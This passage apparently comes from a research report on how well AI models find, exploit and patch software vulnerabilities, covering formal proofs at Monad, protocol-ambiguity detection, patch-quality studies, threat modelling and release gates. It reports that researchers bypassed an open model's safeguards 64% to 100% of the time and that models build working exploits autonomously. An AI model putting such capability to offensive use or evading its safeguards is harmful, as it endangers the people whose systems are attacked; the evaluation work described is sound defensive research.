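When models failed on Tier 1, they had usually identified the right weakness but could not turn it into a working program in time. With known logic bugs, Mythos 5 mostly failed to single out the broken rule. The difference makes sense because the security game defines exactly which property the model has to break. CryptanalysisBench is therefore closer to the informed setting of those experiments than to the blind one. A reviewer who doesn't yet know whether to suspect the algorithm, the code or the timing has a harder task than the one the benchmark tests.

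More time helped Mythos 5 program its attacks. When Fluri and colleagues gave the model sixteen hours per task instead of two, its Tier 1 score rose from 42 to 47 of the 49 algorithms. In Tier 2, 57 failures became successes, and in about 49 of those cases the model had already located the weakness in the shorter run. Twelve earlier successes became failures, which the researchers attribute to chance. In the longer runs, the model also broke nine more algorithms at full strength, again mostly through bugs in the supplied code.

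## Protocol and system designs checked against specifications

CryptanalysisBench could score attacks on algorithms because a security game defines what counts as a break. Most protocols and systems have no such game. Before anyone can prove a design safe, someone has to write a formal specification, which describes mathematically what the system does and which property it must satisfy.

A machine-checked proof is an argument detailed enough for a small program, the proof checker, to verify every step. The proof must cover even unlikely cases, so attempting one can expose what a reviewer missed. For example, the transfer service's signed orders carry no sequence number. A proof that the server carries out each order at most once must cover every sequence of messages, including one in which the same order arrives twice. The server has no rule for rejecting the second copy, so the proof cannot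 be completed, which exposes the replay flaw.

Proofs also provide rare evidence about what models miss. A finished proof rules out any remaining violation of the property within the system description it covers, so the flaws that people fixed to complete the proof form a nearly complete list for that property. Researchers can then test which of those flaws a language model reports when it reviews the original design. Scanning campaigns have no such list, and capture-recapture estimates leave out any bug that neither search can detect.

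### The fee rule of the Monad blockchain

Category Labs has published a detailed case of this kind from its work on Monad, a blockchain on which users send transactions and run small programs called smart contracts. Monad separates consensus from execution for speed. The network's computers first agree on the order of transactions and execute them a little later, so consensus uses account balances that are three blocks old.

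Consensus may therefore accept a transaction from Alice because an old balance covered the fee, even though she has since spent the money. As of June 2026, block execution aborts when it reaches such a transaction, and the chain halts. The Sui blockchain halted in May 2026 after it violated a similar property.

The property is called fee solvency: every transaction that consensus accepts must be able to pay at least its fee when it executes. Monad's design sets aside up to 10 MON, its currency, in each account for fees. If *B* is the account's balance in the last executed state that consensus can see, consensus accepts transactions as long as their fees add up to less than

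min(10, *B*)

Alice can have just under 10 MON in pending fees if she holds 50 MON, and just under 4 MON if she holds 4. Execution cancels any transaction that would spend the reserve on something other than fees, except that some accounts can transfer everything they hold.

Category Labs started the proof from a design document, before any code existed. Writing the proof by hand in the proof assistant Rocq took four person-weeks in July 2025 and soon exposed a flaw. At the end of each transaction, execution checked only the sender's reserve. But Monad lets account owners delegate their accounts to a smart contract, which others can call. A transaction from Bob could therefore cause Alice's contract to move her money, and the check would look only at Bob's balance. If consensus had already accepted a transaction from Alice, she could no longer pay for it. The corrected design checks every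 account whose balance changed, except smart contracts.

In June 2026, Category Labs gave the original document to Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The model missed the sender-only check but found another flaw, which Category Labs considers perhaps more subtle. The exception for emptying an account excluded accounts that had recently started a delegation but not those that had recently ended one. Opus 4.8 explained the problem and gave a counterexample. People had already found this flaw in a manual review and again during the proof.

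Category Labs calls the sender-only check a simple flaw in hindsight and thinks a careful review might have caught it. How simple a flaw seems to a person is evidently a poor guide to whether a model will notice it. This flaw resembles the missing protections that models often overlooked in labelled code, because the check existed and looked reasonable but did not cover every account that needed it.

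### Reviews, proofs and counterexamples

Category Labs also considered letting users choose the size of their reserve, with each change taking effect *K* blocks later, where *K* is the lag between consensus and execution. The design document mishandled increases. If a user raised the reserve in block *n*, consensus could accept a transaction between blocks *n* + *K* and *n* + 2*K* that could not be paid for.

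In a hypothetical case with *K* = 3, an account holds 10 MON and raises its reserve from 1 to 10 MON in block 100, effective from block 103. In block 102, execution still protects only 1 MON, which lets a contract spend the other 9. For block 104, consensus uses the new reserve and the balance after block 101, which is still 10 MON. It therefore accepts a transaction with a fee of 5 MON from an account that now holds 1 MON.

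The proof work exposed this bug before anyone implemented the feature. Category Labs then tried several models on the same document, each at the highest reasoning effort available at the time.

| Model and date | Task | Found the bug? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, January 2026 | Design and prove its own version, then look for a counterexample to the document's | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Review | Yes |
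| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Review | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Attempt a proof | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | Review | No, and it reported false bugs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | Review with an old proof of a different design | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Review | Yes |

GPT-5.2 proved its own design correct. When asked to compare that design with the document's version, it correctly identified its own as stricter but did not mention that the document's version was unsafe. It found a counterexample on the first attempt once asked for one.

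All three trials that involved a proof succeeded, compared with two of the four plain reviews. This difference is suggestive at most, because if the two failures had fallen at random among the seven trials, both would have been among the reviews 29% of the time. Category Labs notes that newer models, working without a proof, found bugs that their predecessors found only with one, but it considers the sample too small to draw firm conclusions. It also can't rule out that the newer models' training data included its earlier proofs or discussions.

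Leakage is less of a concern for two bugs in Monad's code because Category Labs had never discussed them with Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 missed both in ordinary review.

One of these bugs crashed a single computer on Monad's test network. Monad executes many transactions at once, assuming they won't interfere. It records what each transaction assumed about account balances and reruns the transaction if an assumption was false. Developers were adding the reserve check on one branch of the code while another branch changed how these assumptions are recorded. The check read a balance without properly recording what it relied on, so it used a wrong value under some orderings of the transactions. Only one computer crashed because the others happened to run the transactions in a harmless order. Developers fixed the bug long before the main network opened.

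The crash revealed this bug. Category Labs had proved the design correct but had not yet proved that the code matched it. In repeated trials with the code and the design document, Opus 4.8 never found the bug, and the only C++ bug it reported was not real. Category Labs then gave it the formal specification of the faulty function and asked it to sketch a proof. The model did so but overlooked the bug. When asked in the same conversation to look for a counterexample to the specification, it found the bug.

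The rule therefore helped, but only after the request changed. It had also helped in the informed setting of Anthropic's experiment with 21 logic bugs. This was one conversation, and a second attempt might have succeeded anyway. But Category Labs has seen a similar pattern in other work, where agents can spend days trying to prove a false statement and then find a counterexample as soon as someone asks for one. The company now writes the specification, asks for counterexamples, fixes the design and attempts the proof last.

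The other bug was in code for storing data in pages. The code read two 32-byte blocks through a pointer meant for the first. The blocks are adjacent in memory, but the C++ standard forbids this kind of access, so a compiler may assume it never happens and generate wrong code. In a small example of the same mistake, GCC gave no warning, and the compiled program overwrote a value and then reported the old one. An attempt to prove the storage code correct exposed the bug. Opus 4.8 missed it even when asked specifically for violations of this sort, although it did find a bug in an unrelated function that nobody had proved correct.

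Opus 4.8 found two of the five flaws by ordinary review (95% confidence interval 5% to 85%). This result can't be used as an estimate of its recall on protocol design errors, because only three of the five flaws are design errors and Category Labs had reason to include the misses, having written its report to show what formal verification catches and models miss. Opus 4.8 also now has stronger successors. Still, the case shows that a strong model can review a short design document and find a subtle flaw but overlook a serious one in the same document.

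### Standards that leave a case undecided

The sender-only check was a design error, like HAWK's weakness. The missing balance assumption was a coding error, because the code departed from a sound design. Standards written in ordinary language can also fail by leaving behavior unspecified, so that two programs both follow the standard and still behave differently.

Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, looked for gaps and ambiguities in the standards for 5G mobile networks. They treat a protocol as a set of state machines, each of which moves from a state *s* to a new state when it receives a message *m*. Let Δ(*s*, *m*) be the set of next states that the standard allows. If the set has one member, the standard determines the next state. If it is empty, there is a gap, and someone has to write the missing rule. If it has two or more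 members, there is a fork, and someone has to narrow the text or make the choice explicit.

One gap in the standard is that it doesn't say what a base station should do when a command to end some of a phone's data sessions lists one that is no longer active, which happens routinely in live networks. OpenAirInterface, an open-source implementation, ignores the outdated entry and ends the other listed sessions. srsRAN, another open-source implementation, rejects the whole command and disconnects the phone.

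A gap in a specification is hard to search for because no word or sentence marks it. When Dang and colleagues asked models to list what a standard leaves open, the models repeatedly reported one kind of gap, where the standard doesn't say what happens if an optional field is absent. Their system, SpecLens, uses narrower questions about one procedure at a time, such as when a step applies, what it changes, in what order steps may happen and whether a step must eventually happen. An ordinary program then compares the possible behaviours and discards cases where the difference could never be observed.

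This structure mattered more than model strength for problems that span several steps. Such problems made up 50% to 60% of SpecLens's findings with GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest version tested, compared with about 30% of the findings from the full GPT-5.4 given a plain request.

SpecLens, running on GPT-5.4 mini, made 197 proposals about 36 procedures in six protocols. Comparing the source code of the two implementations confirmed 40 of them. Two experts on the standards checked the other 157 against the text; both accepted 145, and both rejected two. In total, 185 of the 197 proposals (94%) were either confirmed by the code comparison or accepted by both experts.

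The experts had to judge most of the proposals, though they did not have to find anything themselves, and their judgement decides any case that the code can't settle. Running code provided an independent check on some of the results. Across proposals from all three models that SpecLens used, Dang and colleagues demonstrated 60 cases in which the two implementations behaved differently. In 32 of these, the implementations took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. SpecLens also designed the tests, and 37 of the 60 ran without changes.

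Stronger models that planned their own search were less precise. Dang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 whole standards and let them write scripts. Of the 530 findings, 244 (46%) were genuine. In another 185 (35%), the models treated a choice that the standard deliberately leaves open as an omission. In one of these, the model quoted the clause that leaves the decision to the network operator.

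The gap between 94% and 46% probably overstates SpecLens's advantage. The experts accepted a proposal if no statement in the standard settled the case, and SpecLens deliberately doesn't filter out looseness that the standard's writers intended. Forks made up 105 of the 145 proposals that both experts accepted, and some of those may be intended choices that the stricter sorting of the 530 findings would have rejected.

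Dang and colleagues report no recall, because nobody has a full list of the cases that these standards leave undecided. As a partial substitute, they compare Opus 5 with SpecLens on four procedures. Opus 5 fully recovered 14 of SpecLens's 36 findings and at best partly recovered the other 22. The three models behind SpecLens also differed in what they found. Only 5% to 17% of the findings came from all three models, and 28% to 54% came from at least two, depending on how strictly Dang and colleagues matched them.

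The method also works on DNS, the much older system that translates domain names into addresses. When someone updates a domain's records, the standard requires the server to increase a serial number but doesn't say by how much. After one update with three changes, two servers increased the number by one and another increased it by three. The difference has little practical effect, but it shows that decades of use don't remove every ambiguity. DNS is also harder to check because its rules are spread over many documents, and one document may settle a case that another leaves open.

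These results are more informative about ambiguity than about protocol design errors in the strict sense. Dang and colleagues looked for disagreements between implementations rather than exploitable flaws, although they note that several findings are already exploitable. Comparing implementations also can't reveal a flaw that all of them share. For example, two faithful versions of the transfer service would both accept a replayed order, so the test would find no disagreement.

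### Proofs for 123 libraries

Writing a separate specification for every program takes expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way to avoid much of this work, which was developed with the verification company Theorem. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already runs fuzzers on many open-source libraries, and each fuzz test specifies which function to call and what counts as a failure. The researchers turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved them for 123 libraries.

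According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covers 239 entry points, the places where a test hands data to a library. For each, the theorem has roughly this form:

for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, the program run on *x* exits normally

A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed check. The proof covers all of these inputs, of which a fuzzer can test only a tiny fraction. Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

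The proofs are about the compiled program rather than its source code, so they do not depend on trusting the compiler. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, put the total at 180 million lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion, but 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would total about 143 million, much closer to 180 million.

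OpenNET reports that while working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included logic errors and memory-safety bugs, such as a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat that has its own CVE number. This is strong evidence that years of fuzzing leave memory-safety bugs behind. It is weaker evidence about what models miss, because nobody has reported how many of these bugs Claude would have found in an ordinary code review.

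The count of 123 also includes only successes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, along with proofs for those that needed no code changes. Other targets needed changes, so their users get the guarantee only once they run the repaired version.

The theorem covers both spatial and temporal memory errors. It excludes most races, because the proofs assume a single-threaded program. It also doesn't require correct output, so an image decoder that turned every picture blue would satisfy it. So would a cryptographic library whose running time leaked its key. The work therefore adds to the advantage that memory-safety bugs already had over other classes.

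Proving that a program gives correct answers requires a specification of those answers. For some programs, a public standard can serve as that specification. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

### What a proof leaves open

A Claude agent put a similar guarantee to the test on lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in the language Lean. One of its main theorems states that, for any data *d* smaller than 1 GB,

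decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the audit. Its author removed the proofs and documentation so that the agent would not give up early on seeing that the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, using sanitizers to detect memory errors. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory-safety bug in the library's own code.

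It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs, and let a malformed archive exhaust the computer's memory. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs, so it could affect other Lean programs too. Every proof about a Lean program assumes this code is correct.

The audit's result is mostly a success for verification, and it matches earlier experience with CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. Testing in 2011 found bugs in CompCert's unverified parts and none in its verified optimizations. But users run the whole program, and they may not know where the verified part ends. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that their makers promote as verified. The makers reply that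 nobody has found a bug in the verified code itself, which can be true even if all five vulnerabilities are real.

A proof with a narrow scope is easier to defend when its assumptions are explicit. The Ethereum Foundation examined a proof about SP1, a system that certifies that a program ran correctly, and listed what the proof assumes, including the correctness of the proof checker, a translation of the processor's specification, the consistency of memory, and the contents of certain lookup tables. Anthropic's 123-library proofs also assume a simplified version of Linux on a RISC-V processor, a design used in far fewer computers than Intel's x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a later proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux.

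Even with sound assumptions, a proof may describe a different program from the one people run. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned essentially the model published in the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying method. This model passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such specifications from leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program. A flawless proof about one of them could still miss a bug in the code, as happened with Monad's reserve check.

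The statement may also be weaker than it looks. The lean-zip theorem above would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged, which is one reason the library has further proofs about the compression format. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model had to formalize a deliberately false claim, that 3^(*x*+2) = 51 if 3^*x* = 5. The correct value is 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the condition can never hold and the false claim becomes provable.

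Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in concluding that specifications need expert attention, because their employer, Runtime Verification, sells that expertise. Category Labs reached a similar conclusion from its own projects, where the main human task is increasingly to judge whether a theorem states the right thing.

That judgement can be hard even for people who know the system well, as Monad shows. Its fee-solvency proof rests on seven assumptions about how transactions execute, and nobody has yet proved that the consensus software, written in Rust, matches the design. The property was also incomplete. An internal review found that execution was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. This violated no theorem, because fee solvency requires only that accepted transactions can pay. Category Labs has since stated the missing property, that execution should cancel a transaction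 only if letting it through could leave a later one unable to pay.

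## Consequences for threat models

A threat model describes what a system protects, from whom, and what the attacker can do. For the transfer service, the things to protect might be customers' balances and secret codes, and the likely attackers might be dishonest customers. The security team might assume that such a customer can read the service's code and send the server any message, but can't log in as an administrator. Security teams use these assumptions to decide which defences are worth building.

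The evidence supports estimating separately how likely an attacker's model is to find each class of vulnerability. A single line such as "the attacker has a capable AI model" would treat every flaw in the service as equally exposed. An attacker with a current model will probably find the unchecked copy of the customer's note. Whether they would find the missing ownership check is less certain, because the best model in Semgrep's test found 38% of such flaws and Mythos found 14%. No study gives a recall figure for timing leaks, so a careful team will assume that an attacker's model can find them and that its own model can't.

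Each estimate in a threat model needs a date. Blind scores on Anthropic's 21 logic bugs have risen so much that a threat model from autumn 2025 is already badly out of date for logic bugs.

In their April essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie also argue that models are probably weakest on software unlike their training data, such as medical device firmware, industrial control systems and regional banking software. But an attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks. This is consistent with the informed experiments with logic bugs, although nobody has published such an experiment on banking software.

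An attacker who finds a flaw must also build an exploit, a working way to use it, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. How hard that is depends on the class. Carlini and colleagues expected a 16-year-old out-of-bounds write in FFmpeg to be difficult to exploit, and Mythos Preview couldn't build a working exploit for a memory bug it had found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart. A missing ownership check takes almost no further work to exploit, because an attacker can do the damage with an ordinary request. A class that models find less often can therefore be more urgent to defend against.

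### How soon open models catch up

Restricting a strong model protects people only until an unrestricted one matches it. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares these models with the best closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In longer simulated attacks on a network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

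The lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and the networks had no active defenders. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

AISI cautioned that these results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close. Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong capabilities for building complete exploits on its own. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it built 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. By October 6, GLM-5.3 had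 been available for download for more than a month, so it was released no more than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had said it would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. But Fasano and colleagues bypassed the released model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and had defended its own decision to restrict access. AISI, which has no such interest, also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

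The lag differs between finding and exploiting flaws. According to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen report, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, but at exploiting them GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the lag in finding flaws may be about three months or less. Complete attacks remain harder. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model.

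Only one comparison covers a single vulnerability class, and it shows no lag. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports Semgrep's results for missing ownership checks as F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

GLM-5.2 scored about 39% and Anthropic's Claude Code 32% to 37%. These figures don't include Mythos, although the article's headline says that GLM-5.2 matched it. Mythos's results in Semgrep's later test work out to an F1 of about 24%. The two tests may not be comparable, but nothing in them suggests that restricting Mythos delayed attackers looking for this kind of flaw.

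Price also affects the threat estimate, because an attacker using a cheaper model could repeat a search more times on the same budget, which would raise the chance of finding a rare bug. AISI estimates that a long network run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that the warnings lack evidence of harm. According to Blanco, Lambert noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is a reasonable check on predictions of immediate disaster. But about a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

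### Who gains in the long run

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually. Existing code contains a finite number of flaws that a given model can find, and each fix removes one for every attacker. Defenders also know what their software should do and can scan each change before release, while attackers have to wait for the code to ship. Fuzzing is a precedent, since it helped attackers, as people had feared, but has since become a routine part of defending open-source software. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers may gain in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. For memory-safety bugs, defenders' prospects are even better than the comparison with fuzzing suggests, because a finished proof can rule out the whole class within its scope.

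The opposing view is that the supply of flaws won't run out. Two searches of the same code often find different flaws, so defenders who scan first will remove only some of the flaws an attacker will find, and the attacker needs only one that they missed. Each new model also finds flaws that its predecessors missed, and developers keep writing code. Fixes are slow, too. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost none had a patch and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to understand why.

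A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose developers introduce *a* new flaws of some class each month, a scan before release catches a share *r* of them, and maintainers fix a share *f* of the open flaws each month. The number of open flaws, *N*, settles where as many arrive as leave:

*a*(1 − *r*) = *fN*, so *N* = *a*(1 − *r*) / *f*

With ten new flaws a month and 20% of open flaws fixed each month, *N* is 50 without scanning. If scans catch 57% of new flaws, as GPT-5.5 did in the Airbnb tests, *N* falls to about 22. If they catch 80%, it falls to 10. The formula leaves out flaws that were in the code at the start, so clearing them affects the transition but not the long run. But if maintainers fix only 2% of open flaws each month, *N* is 100 even when scans catch 80%.

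Evidence on the fixing rate is mixed. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, which shows that a large organisation can fix many at once. But across the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, its reports outnumbered new patches by more than six to one between May and November.

Low overlap matters most for classes with middling recall. Suppose a program has *n* flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability *r*, independently of each other. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed is

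1 − (1 − *r*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If an attacker and a defender search independently for the same ten flaws with equal recall, the chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed is 72% at a recall of 14%, 94% at 50% and 39% at 95%. When recall is very low, neither side finds much, and when it is very high, the defender misses little. As models improve at finding missing access checks, the danger could therefore rise before it falls. Real searches aren't fully independent because some flaws are easy for every model, which lowers the risk, but attackers raise it if they run many searches.

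Independent teams could do most to settle the dispute by scanning a fixed set of programs with each new model. If defenders are running out of flaws to find in a class, the teams should find fewer confirmed flaws of that class in unchanged code each round, and their findings should increasingly overlap. Researchers would also need to know how many exploited flaws an earlier scan could have found.

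So far the only evidence comes from isolated cases. AISLE's six late finds in curl show that it still had undiscovered vulnerabilities. But six is a small number for such a widely used program, so curl may be closer to running out of them than most programs are.

### Finding is not fixing

The fixing rate matters only if the fixes work. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this at the password-manager company 1Password. They chose six serious flaws disclosed between March and May 2026, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix had to change several files, functions or code paths. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per flaw, using nine prompts of varying accuracy and three ways of working, from a single attempt to free exploration. They excluded 400 of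 the 6,480 patches because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

Of the rest, 26.0% were fully correct, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Another 20.1% closed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. When the prompt contained only accurate guidance, 31% of patches were fully correct, compared with 15% when it described the wrong cause or fix. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

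Trail of Bits objected to the study's design, and Wheeler summarizes the objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and the models used only their default reasoning settings. News summaries also often omitted that the study covered only complex flaws. In its own count, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw.

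The two results measure different things. Suppose customers can order transfers through the app or the website, and neither checks who owns the account. A patch that adds the check only to the app would block an exploit written for the app and count towards the 86%, but not towards the 26%, because the website still has the flaw. A patch that rejected every transfer would also block the exploit. Trail of Bits itself considers 86% far too generous as a measure of full repair. The two percentages also cover different numbers of patches, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share that blocked the exploit but failed otherwise.

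Even some patches that passed 1Password's stricter test were fragile. More than a third of those that closed the flaw blocked a route to the dangerous code instead of removing the code. In Spring AI, a Java framework, both models often filtered certain characters from user input but left the unsafe evaluator in place, where some other input might still reach it.

1Password's 26% also has weaknesses. The two models graded the patches, and people reviewed their disagreements. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the agents could do. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique, objects that the study has no human baseline and points to two projects in which the maintainers' first fix was also defective. Two cases can't show how often human fixes are defective, but the objection is fair because the study doesn't show that human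 developers would have done better.

Models do better on less demanding sets of flaws. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, the best agents correctly fixed about 45 of 63 flaws (71%), compared with 33 for the 2025 baseline. Wheeler also describes PatchBench, 213 C and C++ tasks that test whether a patch fixes the whole flaw and preserves the program's functions. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and every agent failed on the same 67.

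None of these results compares vulnerability classes. Missing access rules are probably among the harder flaws for a model to fix, because writing the check requires knowing who should have access. A public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. K-REPRO triggered more than half of the bugs using kernel patches as a guide, so an incomplete patch may draw attention to a flaw that is still there.

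### What an empty report means

An empty report on the transfer service provides different amounts of evidence about each class. Let π be the chance, before the scan, that the code contains a particular flaw, and *r* the model's recall on that class. After an empty report, the chance is

π(1 − *r*) / (1 − π*r*)

If π is 50%, a recall of 95% reduces the chance to about 5%. A recall of 14%, like that of Mythos on missing access checks, reduces it only to 46%. For the timing leak, recall is unknown, so the chance could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Where recall is low or unmeasured, security has to depend mostly on other defences.

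| Class | Value of an empty report | Defence that doesn't depend on the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory bugs | Useful if several runs tested their suspicions with a sanitizer | Memory-safe language |
| Temporal memory bugs | Less useful, because models miss more of them | Memory-safe language |
| Race conditions | Low, because the harmful order may never have occurred | Locks or database transactions |
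| Logic flaws | Low, unless the model had the rules | Explicit access rules with tests |
| Side channels | Very low, because nobody has measured recall | Constant-time tools |
| Protocol design errors | Very low if the model saw only the code | Formal specification and expert design review |

Memory-safe languages don't prevent every memory bug. Mythos Preview found one in a virtual machine monitor written in such a language. Software that controls hardware has to handle raw memory somewhere, and the bug was in an operation that the language exempts from its checks. The language still helps, because reviewers can concentrate on the few places that use such operations. Rust's safe code also prevents data races, but it wouldn't prevent the lost payment in the transfer service, because that race involves a balance in a database. The service needs to check the balance and debit it in a single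 transaction.

For access control, developers can write the rule once, in a single function that every debit must pass through. New code that debits an account can then skip the check only by bypassing that function, and an automatic test can look for such bypasses. Defenders can also give their model the written rule, while an attacker without inside knowledge has to infer what the bank intended. This may be the defenders' best chance of a lasting advantage outside memory safety, if stated rules help as much in web applications as they did in libraries.

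Constant-time tools have to run again whenever the compiler or processor changes. For the replay flaw, a formal specification and expert review save the most work if done before launch, because adding a sequence number to a signed order later means changing the server and every customer's app. The server also stays open to replay for as long as it accepts the old format.

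## Which evaluations should gate a release

Before an AI company releases a model, it has to judge how much the model would help an attacker. A release gate is a test result that determines whether, to whom or with what safeguards the company releases the model. Current thresholds are defined by the harm a model could do, without reference to vulnerability classes. The classes therefore affect the release decision only through the choice of tests, most of which are weighted towards memory-safety bugs.

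### Thresholds and their consequences

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

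On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards against attackers using the model and against the model attacking systems on its own. It released Astra on September 3. Ordinary users got a version that refuses much security work, while a small group of testers got access for advanced work.

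The threshold therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol also meet the Critical threshold, according to the GPT-6.2 system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Anthropic sets safeguards partly by comparing models. According to its system card, Claude Sonnet 5 is much weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so its safeguards resemble those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. This assumes that one overall ranking shows how dangerous each model is. But Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos in Semgrep's test on missing access checks, so ranking them on that vulnerability class would reverse their order.

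Other frameworks also define the risk by its consequences. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set its cyber threshold by how much a model helps with high-impact attacks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Neither sets a separate threshold for each vulnerability class.

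Government evaluators add an outside check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had passed a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

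AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) lists important limits: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI published the result on December 1, two weeks after OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card. In the immediate official response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

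### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

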